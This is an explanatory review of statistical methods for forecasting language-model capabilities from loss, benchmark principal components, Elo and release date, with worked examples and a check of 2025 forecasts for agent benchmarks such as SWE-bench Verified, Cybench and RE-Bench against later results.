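They also predicted how well a model with 3.3 billion parameters would do on test questions after training on a new corpus. Its training compute was about 20 times the largest training compute in the fit. They had eight small models trained on the new corpus and a large model trained on FineWeb-Edu. The table gives the average error in the predicted loss on correct answers.

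| Test | Translated from FineWeb-Edu training loss | Fitted to compute, new corpus only | Assuming the new data make no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| MMLU, science and technology | 6.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |

Ignoring the change of data produces the largest errors, from 9% to 25%. The translation is clearly more accurate, but it is only modestly better than fitting the new models against compute, and slightly worse on one of the four tests. These are errors in loss, and converting loss to accuracy would add more error.

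Outsiders can rarely do this, because they would need to train small models on a developer's unpublished data. Measuring every finished model's loss on the same text is not a substitute. When O'Neill and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models before doing any fine-tuning themselves, lower loss was associated with better performance within each family on all four tasks. Pooled across families, the correlation between loss and performance was weak (−0.35). On some tasks, Llama models had lower losses than Qwen models of similar size but performed worse. Different tokenizers may explain part of this, because the losses are per token.

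A loss-based fit therefore applies only to base models trained on one data distribution, with all losses measured on the same text. It does not extend to post-trained models, because post-training can change behaviour without a matching change in pretraining loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that just removing duplicates from The Pile moved the curve slightly, and nobody has established how much the data can change before a forecaster needs a new curve. Even within these limits, the evidence covers only losses and test scores. None of these studies checked whether models with equal loss are equally likely to deceive or flatter.

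## A capability score built from benchmarks across 21 model families

A fit against loss works only for models trained on the same data distribution, and different developers rarely use the same one. Ruan and colleagues avoid this problem by describing each model through its results on standard benchmarks, regardless of its training data and recipe. They call the resulting fits observational scaling laws. They hypothesize that two models with the same benchmark profile will do about equally well on a new task, even if one needed ten times as much compute to reach that profile. If so, one curve can fit models from every family.

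### Principal components on a small table

A model's scores on the eight benchmarks tend to rise together, so a few numbers can capture most of the information in them. Principal component analysis finds these numbers. It first subtracts each benchmark's average. The first component is the weighted sum of the centred scores that varies most across models, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

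Here is the method applied to five of the models in Ruan and colleagues' data, with benchmark scores in per cent:

| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval (programming) | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 26.5 | 67.1 | 8.5 | −33.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama 7B | 35.7 | 77.8 | 12.8 | −21.2 | −3.1 |
| Llama 65B | 63.9 | 86.1 | 23.2 | 8.3 | −12.5 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 55.0 | 75.8 | 47.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
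| Qwen1.5 72B | 77.2 | 86.0 | 45.1 | 31.8 | −2.3 |

The first component's weights are 0.752 for MMLU, 0.231 for HellaSwag and 0.618 for HumanEval. CodeLlama 34B is 3.3 points above average on MMLU, 2.8 below on HellaSwag and 20.2 above on HumanEval, so its score is

$$0.752 \times 3.3 - 0.231 \times 2.8 + 0.618 \times 20.2 = 14.3.$$

HellaSwag gets a small weight partly because its scores span a narrower range. The second component's weights are −0.47, −0.46 and 0.75, so it is high for models whose programming results are strong relative to their other results. The first component accounts for 87% of the variance in this table, and the first two together account for 99%.

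Llama 65B and CodeLlama 34B had nearly the same training compute, 5.5 × 10²³ and 5.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. Their scores on the first component are fairly close, but their scores on the second are 27 points apart. A forecaster couldn't infer from compute alone that CodeLlama specialises in programming.

Ruan and colleagues did this for 77 base models from 21 families. Besides the three benchmarks above, they used GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, Winogrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and XWinograd (working out what pronouns refer to in several languages). The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. They interpreted the first as general capability, the second as reasoning (with an emphasis on mathematics and code) and the third as programming.

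Some of that 80% comes from the choice of models. The sample runs from 70 million to 180 billion parameters, and scores on almost any two tests will correlate over a range that wide. Among ten leading models released in the same month, the first component would probably explain less of the variance.

### Three equations

Let $B_{i,m}$ be the result of model *m* on benchmark *i*, $S_m$ the list of its component scores, $C_m$ its training compute, *f* its family, and $E_m$ its error rate on some new target task. The method rests on three relations:

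$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^{\top} S_m$$

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

$$\sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

The first equation relates benchmark results to a few capabilities through weights $\gamma_i$ that are the same for every family. It assumes this relationship is linear, which can only be approximately right because scores flatten near chance and near 100%. It also fails for any family that trained on a benchmark's questions.

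In the second, each capability rises linearly with log compute within a family. Each family has its own slope $\theta_f$ and intercept $\nu_f$, which account for differences in efficiency between recipes. This relation is tight for the first component and looser for the next two. It assumes that all members of a family share a recipe.

The third equation gives the target behaviour as a sigmoid of the capabilities, with no family constants, so two models with equal capabilities must have equal error rates on the target, whoever trained them. Transfer between families depends on this assumption. In the fits, the sigmoid also has a factor between 0.8 and 1, which allows for a floor from guessing.

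A forecaster needs only the first and third equations to predict the target for a model that already exists. The second equation adds compute, which is used to forecast a model that has no benchmark results yet or to express a score in FLOPs.

### Converting a score into Llama 2 compute

A weighted sum of principal components has no natural unit. Ruan and colleagues therefore use a form of effective compute: the compute that a reference family, Llama 2, would need to match a given model on the target task. Their published formula for GSM8K, when the model writes out its reasoning, shows how this works. The log-odds of a correct answer, *x*, are a weighted sum of seven benchmark scores (each between 0 and 1) minus 4.77. For Qwen1.5 7B, the sum works out as follows:

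| Benchmark | Weight | Qwen1.5 7B's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5.03 | 0.620 | 3.12 |
| HumanEval | 2.58 | 0.348 | 0.90 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.04 | 0.542 | 1.11 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.75 | 0.511 | 0.89 |
| Winogrande | 0.96 | 0.713 | 0.68 |
| HellaSwag | −0.10 | 0.785 | −0.08 |
| XWinograd | −2.39 | 0.752 | −1.80 |

The total is 4.82, so *x* is 0.05, which is a predicted accuracy of 51%. For the Llama 2 family, a straight line links the same quantity to compute:

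$$x = 2.04 \log_{10} C - 5.53,$$

where *C* is in units of 10²¹ FLOPs. Solving for *C* gives the Llama-2-equivalent compute,

$$\bar C = 10^{(x + 5.53)/2.04}.$$

For Qwen1.5 7B, the exponent is 5.58 / 2.04 = 2.74, so its Llama-2-equivalent compute is about 540 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The same calculation for four other models gives:

| Model | Actual compute (10²¹ FLOPs) | Predicted accuracy | Llama-2-equivalent compute (10²¹ FLOPs) |
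|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 84 | 16% | 80 |
| Llama 2 70B | 840 | 60% | 820 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 168 | 51% | 540 |
| OPT 66B | 71 | 6% | 23 |
| Phi-2 | 23 | 69% | 1,280 |

The two Llama models come out close to their actual compute, as they should. Qwen1.5 7B gets about three times as much out of its compute as Llama 2, and OPT 66B about a third as much. Phi-2 gets 56 times as much, partly because its compute figure of 23 leaves out the compute other models used to generate some of its training text.

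A model's equivalent compute depends on the target task. Under the formula for three-digit subtraction, Phi-2 has an equivalent compute of only 84 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a fifteenth of its figure for word problems. The subtraction formula gives XWinograd a weight of 34.27, although subtraction hardly requires an understanding of pronouns. In the GSM8K formula, XWinograd has a negative weight, so a lower XWinograd score raises a model's predicted performance in mathematics. The benchmarks are so strongly correlated that a regression can give them odd weights and still predict well. Relying on such weights is riskier for a model like Phi-2, whose XWinograd score is unusually low given its other results.

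### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

For the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the performance of the other 30. The targets included four tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had classed as emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Many of the 47 models were already nearly perfect on the two arithmetic tasks, which would have made the test trivial, so the team cut the compute limit for those tasks to a quarter of its original value.

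Component scores predicted the stronger models with much lower squared error than training compute did, and parameter count did worst. Compute also fitted the weaker models poorly, as expected if families differ in efficiency. When the team varied the cutoff to hold out between 60% and 5% of the models, using three components gave a much lower overall error than using compute or parameter count in seven of eight set-ups.

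Compute predicted the average score across all BIG-Bench Hard tasks (a hard subset of BIG-Bench) reasonably well, possibly because averaging removes noise. Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because they captured 97% of the variance and partly because they gave the best predictions in most of their experiments, so the choice depended in part on results they had already seen.

A single model family provides much less data to fit. In a side experiment, the fits against compute for the Qwen1.5 and OPT families each extrapolated accurately on one task and failed on another.

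Component scores also predicted how much models gain from being prompted to write out their reasoning. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K accuracy with direct answers and another to accuracy with written-out reasoning. At a tenth of Llama 2 7B's compute, the two curves are almost equal, at 2% and 3%, so someone who had tested the method only on small models would have concluded that it was useless. Written-out reasoning adds about 10 percentage points at the level of Llama 2 7B and 44 at the level of Llama 2 70B.

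The agent tests used instruction-tuned models, including closed ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, which a fit against compute could not include. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on each of two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and accurately predicted their scores from models that scored more than 10 points lower. However, the held-out models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. When the team held out 20% of the models on AgentBench instead, the fit somewhat underestimated the strongest ones. The closed models' benchmark scores came mostly from the companies' own reports, so their test conditions may have differed from those of the open models.

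Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024, before the models in the last test existed. By September, they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. The forecasts for the emergent tasks were accurate. The GSM8K forecasts were reasonable and more accurate than those from compute, though somewhat off for direct answers. Because nobody could have tuned the formulas to these models, these results are stronger evidence than those from the original split.

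The test is less severe at the very top of the curve, because any S-curve that had started to rise and had the right ceiling would have come close. Llama 3.1 405B had roughly 450 times the compute of Llama 2 7B, and the word-unscrambling formula gives about 95% for a Llama 2 model with that much compute. Models in the middle of the curve are more informative checks.

Ruan and colleagues also used a standard criterion from experimental design to choose model families whose component scores cover the whole space well. Twelve models chosen this way gave nearly the same curves as all 47, whereas random selections did much worse, even with 20 models. A researcher with a new evaluation can therefore fit a first curve after testing about a dozen models.

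### When the target resembles a benchmark in the score

If the target is GSM8K and GSM8K is also one of the benchmarks used to compute the components, the regression could put all its weight on GSM8K and predict the target perfectly. That prediction would be circular, and the forecaster would learn nothing from it. If the score instead included a different test of school mathematics, the forecaster would learn almost as little.

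Ruan and colleagues left GSM8K out of the score whenever the target was arithmetic or GSM8K itself, to keep the score from overlapping with the target. They kept HumanEval when predicting agent scores, and it received a large weight for both agent benchmarks. They take that weight as a sign that programming ability drives agent performance, but it may also mean that parts of the agent tests are programming tests.

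Kearns's (2025) thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows how much the resemblance matters in a larger set of models. Kearns took the results of 4,395 open models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. For each task, Kearns extracted five principal components from the other 18, fitted them to the weaker 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The table gives squared errors on a log-odds scale.

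| Task left out | Error from parameter count | Error from principal components | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about coloured objects | 1.682 | 0.096 | 94% |
| Penguins in a table | 1.112 | 0.094 | 92% |
| Sports understanding | 2.041 | 1.379 | 32% |
| Web of lies | 7.084 | 5.500 | 22% |
| Average of all 19 | 3.561 | 1.473 | 59% |

The first two tasks require recalling attributes from a list, and their scores have a rank correlation of 0.93. When one is left out of the score, the other remains in it and accounts for most of the prediction. Sports understanding and Web of lies, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth, have a correlation of only 0.11. The components still help predict these two, but only slightly.

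A forecaster should therefore check how closely the target resembles the benchmarks in the score before trusting a low error. One way is to remove the most similar benchmarks and refit. If the error rises sharply, the original prediction relied mostly on benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing as the target.

### Forecasting a model that nobody has built

All the predictions so far start from measured benchmark results. These results are enough to estimate an expensive evaluation from cheap ones, but a forecaster must first predict the capability score of a model that hasn't been built. The next section covers a backtest that does this with the first component.

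The second equation could provide that score, but it needs a slope and an intercept for every family, and therefore several models from each. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduce this to one model. They assume that all families improve at the same rate and differ only in their starting point. For skill *k* and family *f*,

$$\text{skill}_{k} = a_{f,k} + b_k \log N + c_k \log D + d_k \log N \log D,$$

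where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Only the intercept $a_{f,k}$ depends on the family, so a single small model can determine it. Benchmark scores then follow from the skills through weights and an S-curve, which can be a plain sigmoid or a rising curve that the fit learns for each benchmark.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks and 30 families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2. They fitted the law with only the smallest model from the test family, then predicted the performance of the larger ones. The errors were similar to or lower than those of the alternatives, which included a version that predicts Ruan and colleagues' components from compute. They also estimated the skills of Llama 3 70B without using its results and predicted its programming score with decent accuracy.

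Because the slopes are shared, you can't tell from one small model whether a developer's larger models improve unusually fast. The method also usually needs that one model, so it can't forecast the first release of a new family. The learned S-curves may not extrapolate to models very different from those in the fit.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, including Maia Polo, 2025) keeps the shared slopes but treats each family's starting point as a random draw from a normal distribution. This pulls the estimate for a family with little data towards the average, which limits the effect of one lucky result. It also allows a range for each forecast. The paper fits four skills, each anchored to one benchmark, to 285 models from 170 families, counting tuned versions as separate families.

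Their fitted coefficients show how much compute leaves out. Take a model with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. Multiplying either number by ten multiplies the compute by ten, but the skills rise by different amounts:

| Change | Mathematics | Instruction following | Common sense | Logic and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters | +1.0 | +0.4 | +1.9 | +1.5 |
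| Ten times the tokens | +1.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +1.0 |

One unit here is one standard deviation of the differences between families. A family one standard deviation better than average at mathematics therefore has an advantage equivalent to a tenfold increase in parameters. When families differ this much, no single curve against parameters or compute can be accurate for all of them.

Cai and colleagues held out models such as Qwen 2 72B and Llama 3 70B but kept smaller models from the same families in the fit. Nearly all the actual scores fell inside the 95% prediction intervals. The intervals were wide for GPQA and MuSR, two difficult reasoning benchmarks where scores did not rise cleanly with size. Most of the width came from scatter in the scores themselves, so adding more families to the fit would not narrow the intervals much.

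They criticise Ruan and colleagues for using separate coefficients for each family, which they say leads to poor fit and weak predictions. That objection is fair for forecasts from compute through the second equation, but it doesn't apply to Ruan and colleagues' main results, which use measured benchmark scores and no family coefficients. The critics' own assumption of equal slopes across families has had little testing, since 285 models in 170 families is fewer than two per family on average. They list family-specific slopes as future work.

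### Whether the score measures capability

A capability score can predict well without measuring what its name suggests. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if its results reflect the trait it is supposed to measure. One sign of this is that tests of the same trait correlate more with each other than with tests of different traits.

Kearns argues that the first principal component fails this standard because it is largely a stand-in for model size. The component explained at least 73% of the variance in each of the 19 experiments, and in one typical case, a curve fitted to log parameter count explained about half of the component's own variation (R² = 0.528). Removing the effect of size also lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

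These figures support a weaker conclusion. Size leaves half of the first component unexplained, and a correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. In Kearns's own tests, the components predicted better than parameter count on all 19 tasks, which a mere stand-in for size could not do. Ruan and colleagues also intended the score to replace compute as a measure of scale, so a strong correlation with size is consistent with that purpose. The objection is a bigger problem for anyone who treats the score as a measure of intelligence.

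A second objection is that principal component analysis has no separate term for quirks of a single benchmark, such as confusing instructions or an awkward answer format, so these can leak into the capability estimates. Kearns proposes a model that gives each benchmark its own error term and lets parameter count influence the capabilities directly. Its average error on held-out tasks was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one task, Temporal sequences. There is no good evidence yet that Kearns's model forecasts better.

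The names of the components are the weakest part. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, but real skills probably aren't. Cai and colleagues found correlations above 0.5 between several of their four skills. The labels can also change with the number of skills in the fit. In *Sloth*, instruction following appears as a separate skill when the fit has three skills, but not when it has two or four. Maia Polo and colleagues found that reasoning, which in their fit includes mathematics, depends mostly on model size, while Cai and colleagues found that mathematics depends more on the amount of training data. Cai and colleagues' mathematics skill is narrower, which may explain the difference, but a developer would get opposite advice from the two papers. A forecaster can use the scores without settling this, as long as the forecast doesn't depend on the components' names.

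### Where the score stops working

A score built from benchmarks can't rise once models answer nearly everything correctly. Combining tests helps, because HellaSwag separates weak models and MMLU separates stronger ones, and the first component stays informative over about five orders of magnitude of compute. But the combined score still has a maximum. In the published formula for AgentBoard, a model with perfect results on all seven benchmarks gets a predicted success rate of only 59%, so the formula can't sensibly predict an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. The leaderboard that supplied most of the data moved to harder tests in 2024 and closed in March 2025, when its creators judged those obsolete too. Replacing the benchmarks creates a new scale, and placing both old and new models on it requires a way to link the tests, such as item response theory.

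Benchmark contamination raises a model's capability score but not the target behaviour. In the GSM8K formula, an extra 10 points on MMLU raises Llama-2-equivalent compute by 76%. This is especially a problem here because the score is the horizontal axis, so a contaminated model looks like a capable model that underperforms on the target. Ruan and colleagues list contamination among the problems their assumptions ignore.

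Phi and the code models have benchmark profiles unlike those of general models. Both started to benefit from written-out reasoning at lower compute than other families, but their gains then grew more slowly. Using more components can accommodate such models if the fit includes similar ones, but for the first model of a new kind there are none to include.

**Behaviours outside the measured skills.** The fits did not follow the trend on a task that requires transcribing words into phonetic symbols, probably because no benchmark in the score tests anything like it. This problem is likely to be worse for dispositions. TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring a disposition, since it tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. In the Pythia family, its score falls from 47.5% at 70 million parameters to 33.0% at 12 billion, while in Qwen1.5 it rises from 38.3% at 0.5 billion to 59.6% at 72 billion.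 General capability increases with size in both families, so a forecaster who knew only that a new model was more capable could not have predicted whether its TruthfulQA score would rise or fall.

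## A backtest of release date, compute, Elo and benchmark scores

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy forecasters lose when they have to predict an unbuilt model's capability score before predicting its results on a new test. They wanted to forecast the frontier, the best result any model has achieved by a given date, for tests of agents (models that use software tools over many steps). In February 2025, they published forecasts for January 2026, early enough to count as a real test.

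### One step or two

They compared four variables: release date, training compute, the first principal component of benchmark scores, and Elo. Elo is a rating system from chess. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site then sets the ratings so that a model rated $\Delta$ points above another should win with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

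A model with a 100-point Elo lead over another wins about 64% of the time. Most leading closed models have a rating, because voters only need to see their answers. But the rating measures what voters like, which includes tone and layout as well as correctness.

A one-step forecast fits a sigmoid from release date or compute to the benchmark. A two-step forecast first fits a straight line from date or compute to a capability measure (Elo or the principal component), then a sigmoid from that measure to the benchmark. That gives two one-step methods and four two-step ones.

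The extra step doesn't make the curve more flexible. If the capability measure is $S = a + bt$ at time $t$, and the benchmark score is $y = \sigma(c + dS)$, then

$$y = \sigma\big((c + da) + db\,t\big),$$

which is again a sigmoid in date. What the two-step method gains is data. The line from date to Elo can use any rated model, including models that nobody has run on the target benchmark. This matters for agent benchmarks, where results are scarce. Pimpale and colleagues had 17 models to work with when they ran their own simple agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

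### The backtest

A backtest checks how well a forecasting method would have predicted past results. Pimpale and colleagues used 38 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored open-weight models on six benchmarks, including GPQA and a harder version of MMLU. Using an expanding window, they fitted the curve to the earliest models, predicted the next ones, added those to the fit, and repeated the process. Holding out models at random would be too lenient, because the fit could then use later models to predict earlier ones.

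They also corrected for overtraining, which is common among small open models, by using the Chinchilla formula to convert compute to effective compute, as in the earlier calculation.

When the value of the variable is already known, the average errors in predicting a benchmark are as follows, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score:

| Variable | Average error |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.068 |
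| Chatbot Arena Elo | 0.080 |
| Log compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

The principal component probably benefits from being computed from benchmark results, which resemble the target more than the user votes behind Elo do. Release date does worst because it is nearly the same for a small model and a large one released in the same week.

### When the variable must be forecast too

The order changes once the forecast has to start from something known in advance.

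| Route to the benchmark | Average error |
|---|---|
| Date, then principal component | 0.082 |
| Date, then Elo | 0.095 |
| Compute alone | 0.119 |
| Compute, then Elo | 0.197 |

(Compute alone has a different error here because this is a separate test.)

Elo was the second-best variable when its value was known, but forecasting it from compute gives the worst result in the table. The reason is that a two-step forecast has two sources of error. If the predicted capability is off by $\delta$, the benchmark forecast is off by roughly $\delta$ times the slope of the sigmoid, on top of the sigmoid's own error. Independent errors add in squares, so

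$$\text{total}^2 \approx \text{first step}^2 + \text{second step}^2.$$

Taking the errors from the earlier table as the second step gives a rough estimate of how much the first step contributes:

| Route | Second step | Total | Implied first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date, then principal component | 0.068 | 0.082 | 0.046 |
| Date, then Elo | 0.080 | 0.095 | 0.051 |
| Compute, then Elo | 0.080 | 0.197 | 0.180 |

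The estimate is crude because the two tests differ and the errors may not be independent. Still, compute appears to predict Elo much less well than date does. One likely reason is that voters respond to how well a developer has tuned a model for conversation, which pretraining compute doesn't measure.

Release date is the best variable to start a forecast with, even though it is the worst for a known model. A forecast of the frontier only concerns the best model at each date, so date's failure to distinguish large models from small ones doesn't matter. Date also doesn't have to be forecast itself, so it adds no error of its own. However, it can't be used to answer questions about a particular model, such as what a developer would gain by doubling its compute.

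These figures are based on very few frontier models, a limitation Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge. A model is at the frontier only if it beats every earlier model, which most of the 38 did not, and the expanding window uses some of the frontier models for its first fit, leaving fewer to test. I would not read anything into the difference between 0.082 and 0.095, but 0.197 is far enough from the rest to be taken more seriously. The backtest also covers open-weight models answering ordinary test questions, while the real forecasts concern agents, many of them built on closed models.

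### The forecasts for January 2026

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date, then benchmark scores from Elo. Using the principal component instead of Elo gave a lower error, but closed models often lack the benchmark results needed to compute that component.

They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Elicitation is the work that goes into getting good performance out of a model through tools, prompts and scaffolding (the software around the model). The low-elicitation forecasts were for a simple agent, and the high-elicitation ones were for the best publicly reported score.

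| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast | Best matching result from 2025 | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | 74.4% | +20 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | 80.9% | −6 points |
| Cybench | Low | 55% | No close match | |
| Cybench | High | 66% | 82% | +16 points |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | 1.13, with more elicitation | Not comparable |

**SWE-bench Verified.** The closest match for low elicitation is the SWE-bench team's "bash only" leaderboard, where every model gets a command line, a simple loop and no special tools. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reproduces entries from this leaderboard, with Claude Opus 4.5 first at 74.4% on 24 November 2025, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 74.2%. Claude 4 Sonnet had already scored 64.8% in July, so models passed the forecast level at least five months early. The exact settings make little difference. *SWE-bench February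 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes a fresh run in which Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with more reasoning.

For high elicitation, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports 80.9%, averaged over five trials. The best leaderboard submission listed in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026), an agent from the company Sonar also built on Opus 4.5, scored 79.2% on 5 December.

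*SWE-ABS* also reran the bash-only agents with stricter tests of their code, and the leading models lost 15 to 19 points. This is a good reason to doubt that the models had solved three quarters of the problems. The 54% forecast was still wrong, because it was for scores on the original tests.

**Cybench.** This benchmark consists of 40 challenges from cybersecurity competitions. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 solved 82% on average with a single attempt at each of 39 challenges, compared with 60% for Sonnet 4.5. As the best public score, 82% belongs with the high-elicitation forecast. But Anthropic gave the model only a code editor, a terminal and standard hacking tools, so the score arguably belongs with the low-elicitation forecast, which would then have missed by 27 points. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of a slightly smaller set when it had ten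 tries.

**RE-Bench** has seven machine-learning research problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code and 1 is an expert's solution. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best result of 2025 as 1.13, by Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the model had 16 two-hour attempts at each problem, that only the best attempt counted on most problems, and that two problems were left out because they need internet access. The forecast of 0.73 was based on results that METR, the organisation behind the benchmark, had obtained with minimal elicitation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* has pass rates from METR's later runs, including 62% for Opus 4.5, but a pass rate can't be converted into a score on this scale. The forecast was probably too low, but it is unclear by how much.

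The high-elicitation forecasts were more accurate than an assumption of no progress. OpenAI had already announced 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified for its o3 model, so assuming no progress would have missed the final 80.9% by 9 points, compared with 6 for the forecast. On Cybench, where the best score had been 35%, it would have missed by 47 points, compared with 16 for the forecast. People in the survey that Epoch AI analyses did about as well as the formula. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were 88% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on Cybench. Their median for RE-Bench was 1.1, which was almost exactly right.

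### The forecast dates

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. They computed 95% intervals by bootstrapping, refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data.

The forecast date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified was around March 2026 with high elicitation (interval October 2025 to September 2027) and January 2028 with low elicitation. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September 2026, run with the same minimal agent as the bash-only leaderboard. The high-elicitation forecast was therefore within about six months of the actual date, while the low-elicitation forecast was at least 16 months too late.

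On Cybench, the high-elicitation forecast was December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. *Cybench*, an unofficial page of notes on Anthropic's results, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a perfect score on 35 of the 40 challenges. That model was available in February 2026, before the interval begins. The interval was therefore probably wrong, though the notes don't quite prove it, because the model would have scored 87.5% if it had failed the other five challenges.

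For a RE-Bench score of 1, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide is unlikely to be wrong, but it is not much use to anyone planning safety measures.

Bootstrapping measures how much the answer depends on which models were in the sample. It can't account for a change in how developers train models, because every resample comes from the same set of older models.

### Which step went wrong

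Both SWE-bench forecasts use the same line from date to Elo, so an error in that line would have made both too low or both too high. Instead, one was 20 points too low and the other 6 points too high. Whatever happened to Elo, at least one of the curves from Elo to the benchmark must have been wrong.

If the low-elicitation forecast follows a plain sigmoid from 54% in January 2026 to 90% in January 2028, its log-odds rise by about 0.085 a month, and it reaches 74.4% about 11 months late. Shifting the date-to-Elo line 11 months earlier would correct that forecast, but it would also raise the high-elicitation forecast for March 2026, which was already too high at 90% against an actual figure of 80.9%.

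The forecasts implied that good elicitation would add 33 points, but the actual gap was about 6. The older models had needed elaborate scaffolding to do well. Developers have since trained models directly on using tools and working through long tasks, which probably explains why a bare command line is now nearly enough. Elo doesn't reflect this change, so a new model may be a much better agent than an older model with a similar rating would have been. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because nearly all the models in their fits predated reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

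The Cybench error can't be divided up in the same way, since either step could have made the forecast too low. Checking the date-to-Elo step directly would require ratings from January 2026 on the same scale as the original fit, because Elo ratings are only meaningful relative to one another. Some indirect evidence suggests that this step also predicted too slow a rise. On a different capability score, Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

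## The Epoch Capabilities Index before and after reasoning models

Frontier progress sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a capability score from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI updates the index as new results come in, and it covers models from the first LLaMA to the newest closed ones. Because it includes models from before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, we can use it to check which fitted trends stopped holding at that point.

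### One capability per model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind the index. Each AI model *m* has a single capability $C_m$, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. A logistic curve joins them:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. If the slope is steep, scores climb from near 0 to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. This is the standard formula for a single exam question, given earlier, applied to a whole benchmark.

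Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, without using release dates or training compute. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

The following invented example shows how the formula compares two models that share only one benchmark.

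| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 120 | 0.1 | 73% | Not tested |
| Medium | 135 | 0.2 | 27% | 88% |
| Hard | 155 | 0.1 | Not tested | 27% |

Solving the formula for capability gives

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\log\frac{y}{1-y},$$

where *y* is the score. The log-odds of 73%, 27% and 88% are about 1, −1 and 2. The older model's capability is therefore 120 + 1/0.1 = 130 according to the easy benchmark and 135 − 1/0.2 = 130 according to the medium one. The newer model comes out at 145 on both of its benchmarks. The models are 15 points apart, although their average scores, 50% and 57.5%, are close. The formula also fills in the blanks, predicting 92% for the newer model on the easy benchmark and 8% for the older one on the hard benchmark.

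Real scores never agree this neatly, so the fitted model matches them only approximately. Estimating the difficulties and slopes also requires other models' scores on the same tests, because four scores from these two models can't determine two capabilities, three difficulties and three slopes.

### What it gains over principal components

Ordinary principal component analysis needs a full table, with every model tested on every benchmark. Ruan and colleagues could build one for eight benchmarks, but nobody has run the first LLaMA and GPT-5 on the same 38 benchmarks. The logistic model uses whatever scores exist, provided enough models share benchmarks.

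The index also handles saturation better than a principal component, which counts a rise from 45% to 55% the same as one from 89% to 99%. In log-odds the second rise is about six times larger, and because the curve relating capability to score is nearly flat near 100%, the fit treats scores there as weak evidence about capability. When models max out one benchmark, Epoch AI can add a harder one to the same scale, so the index has no ceiling like the one that limited the AgentBoard formula to 59%. On the hardest benchmarks, nearly every model is on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result.

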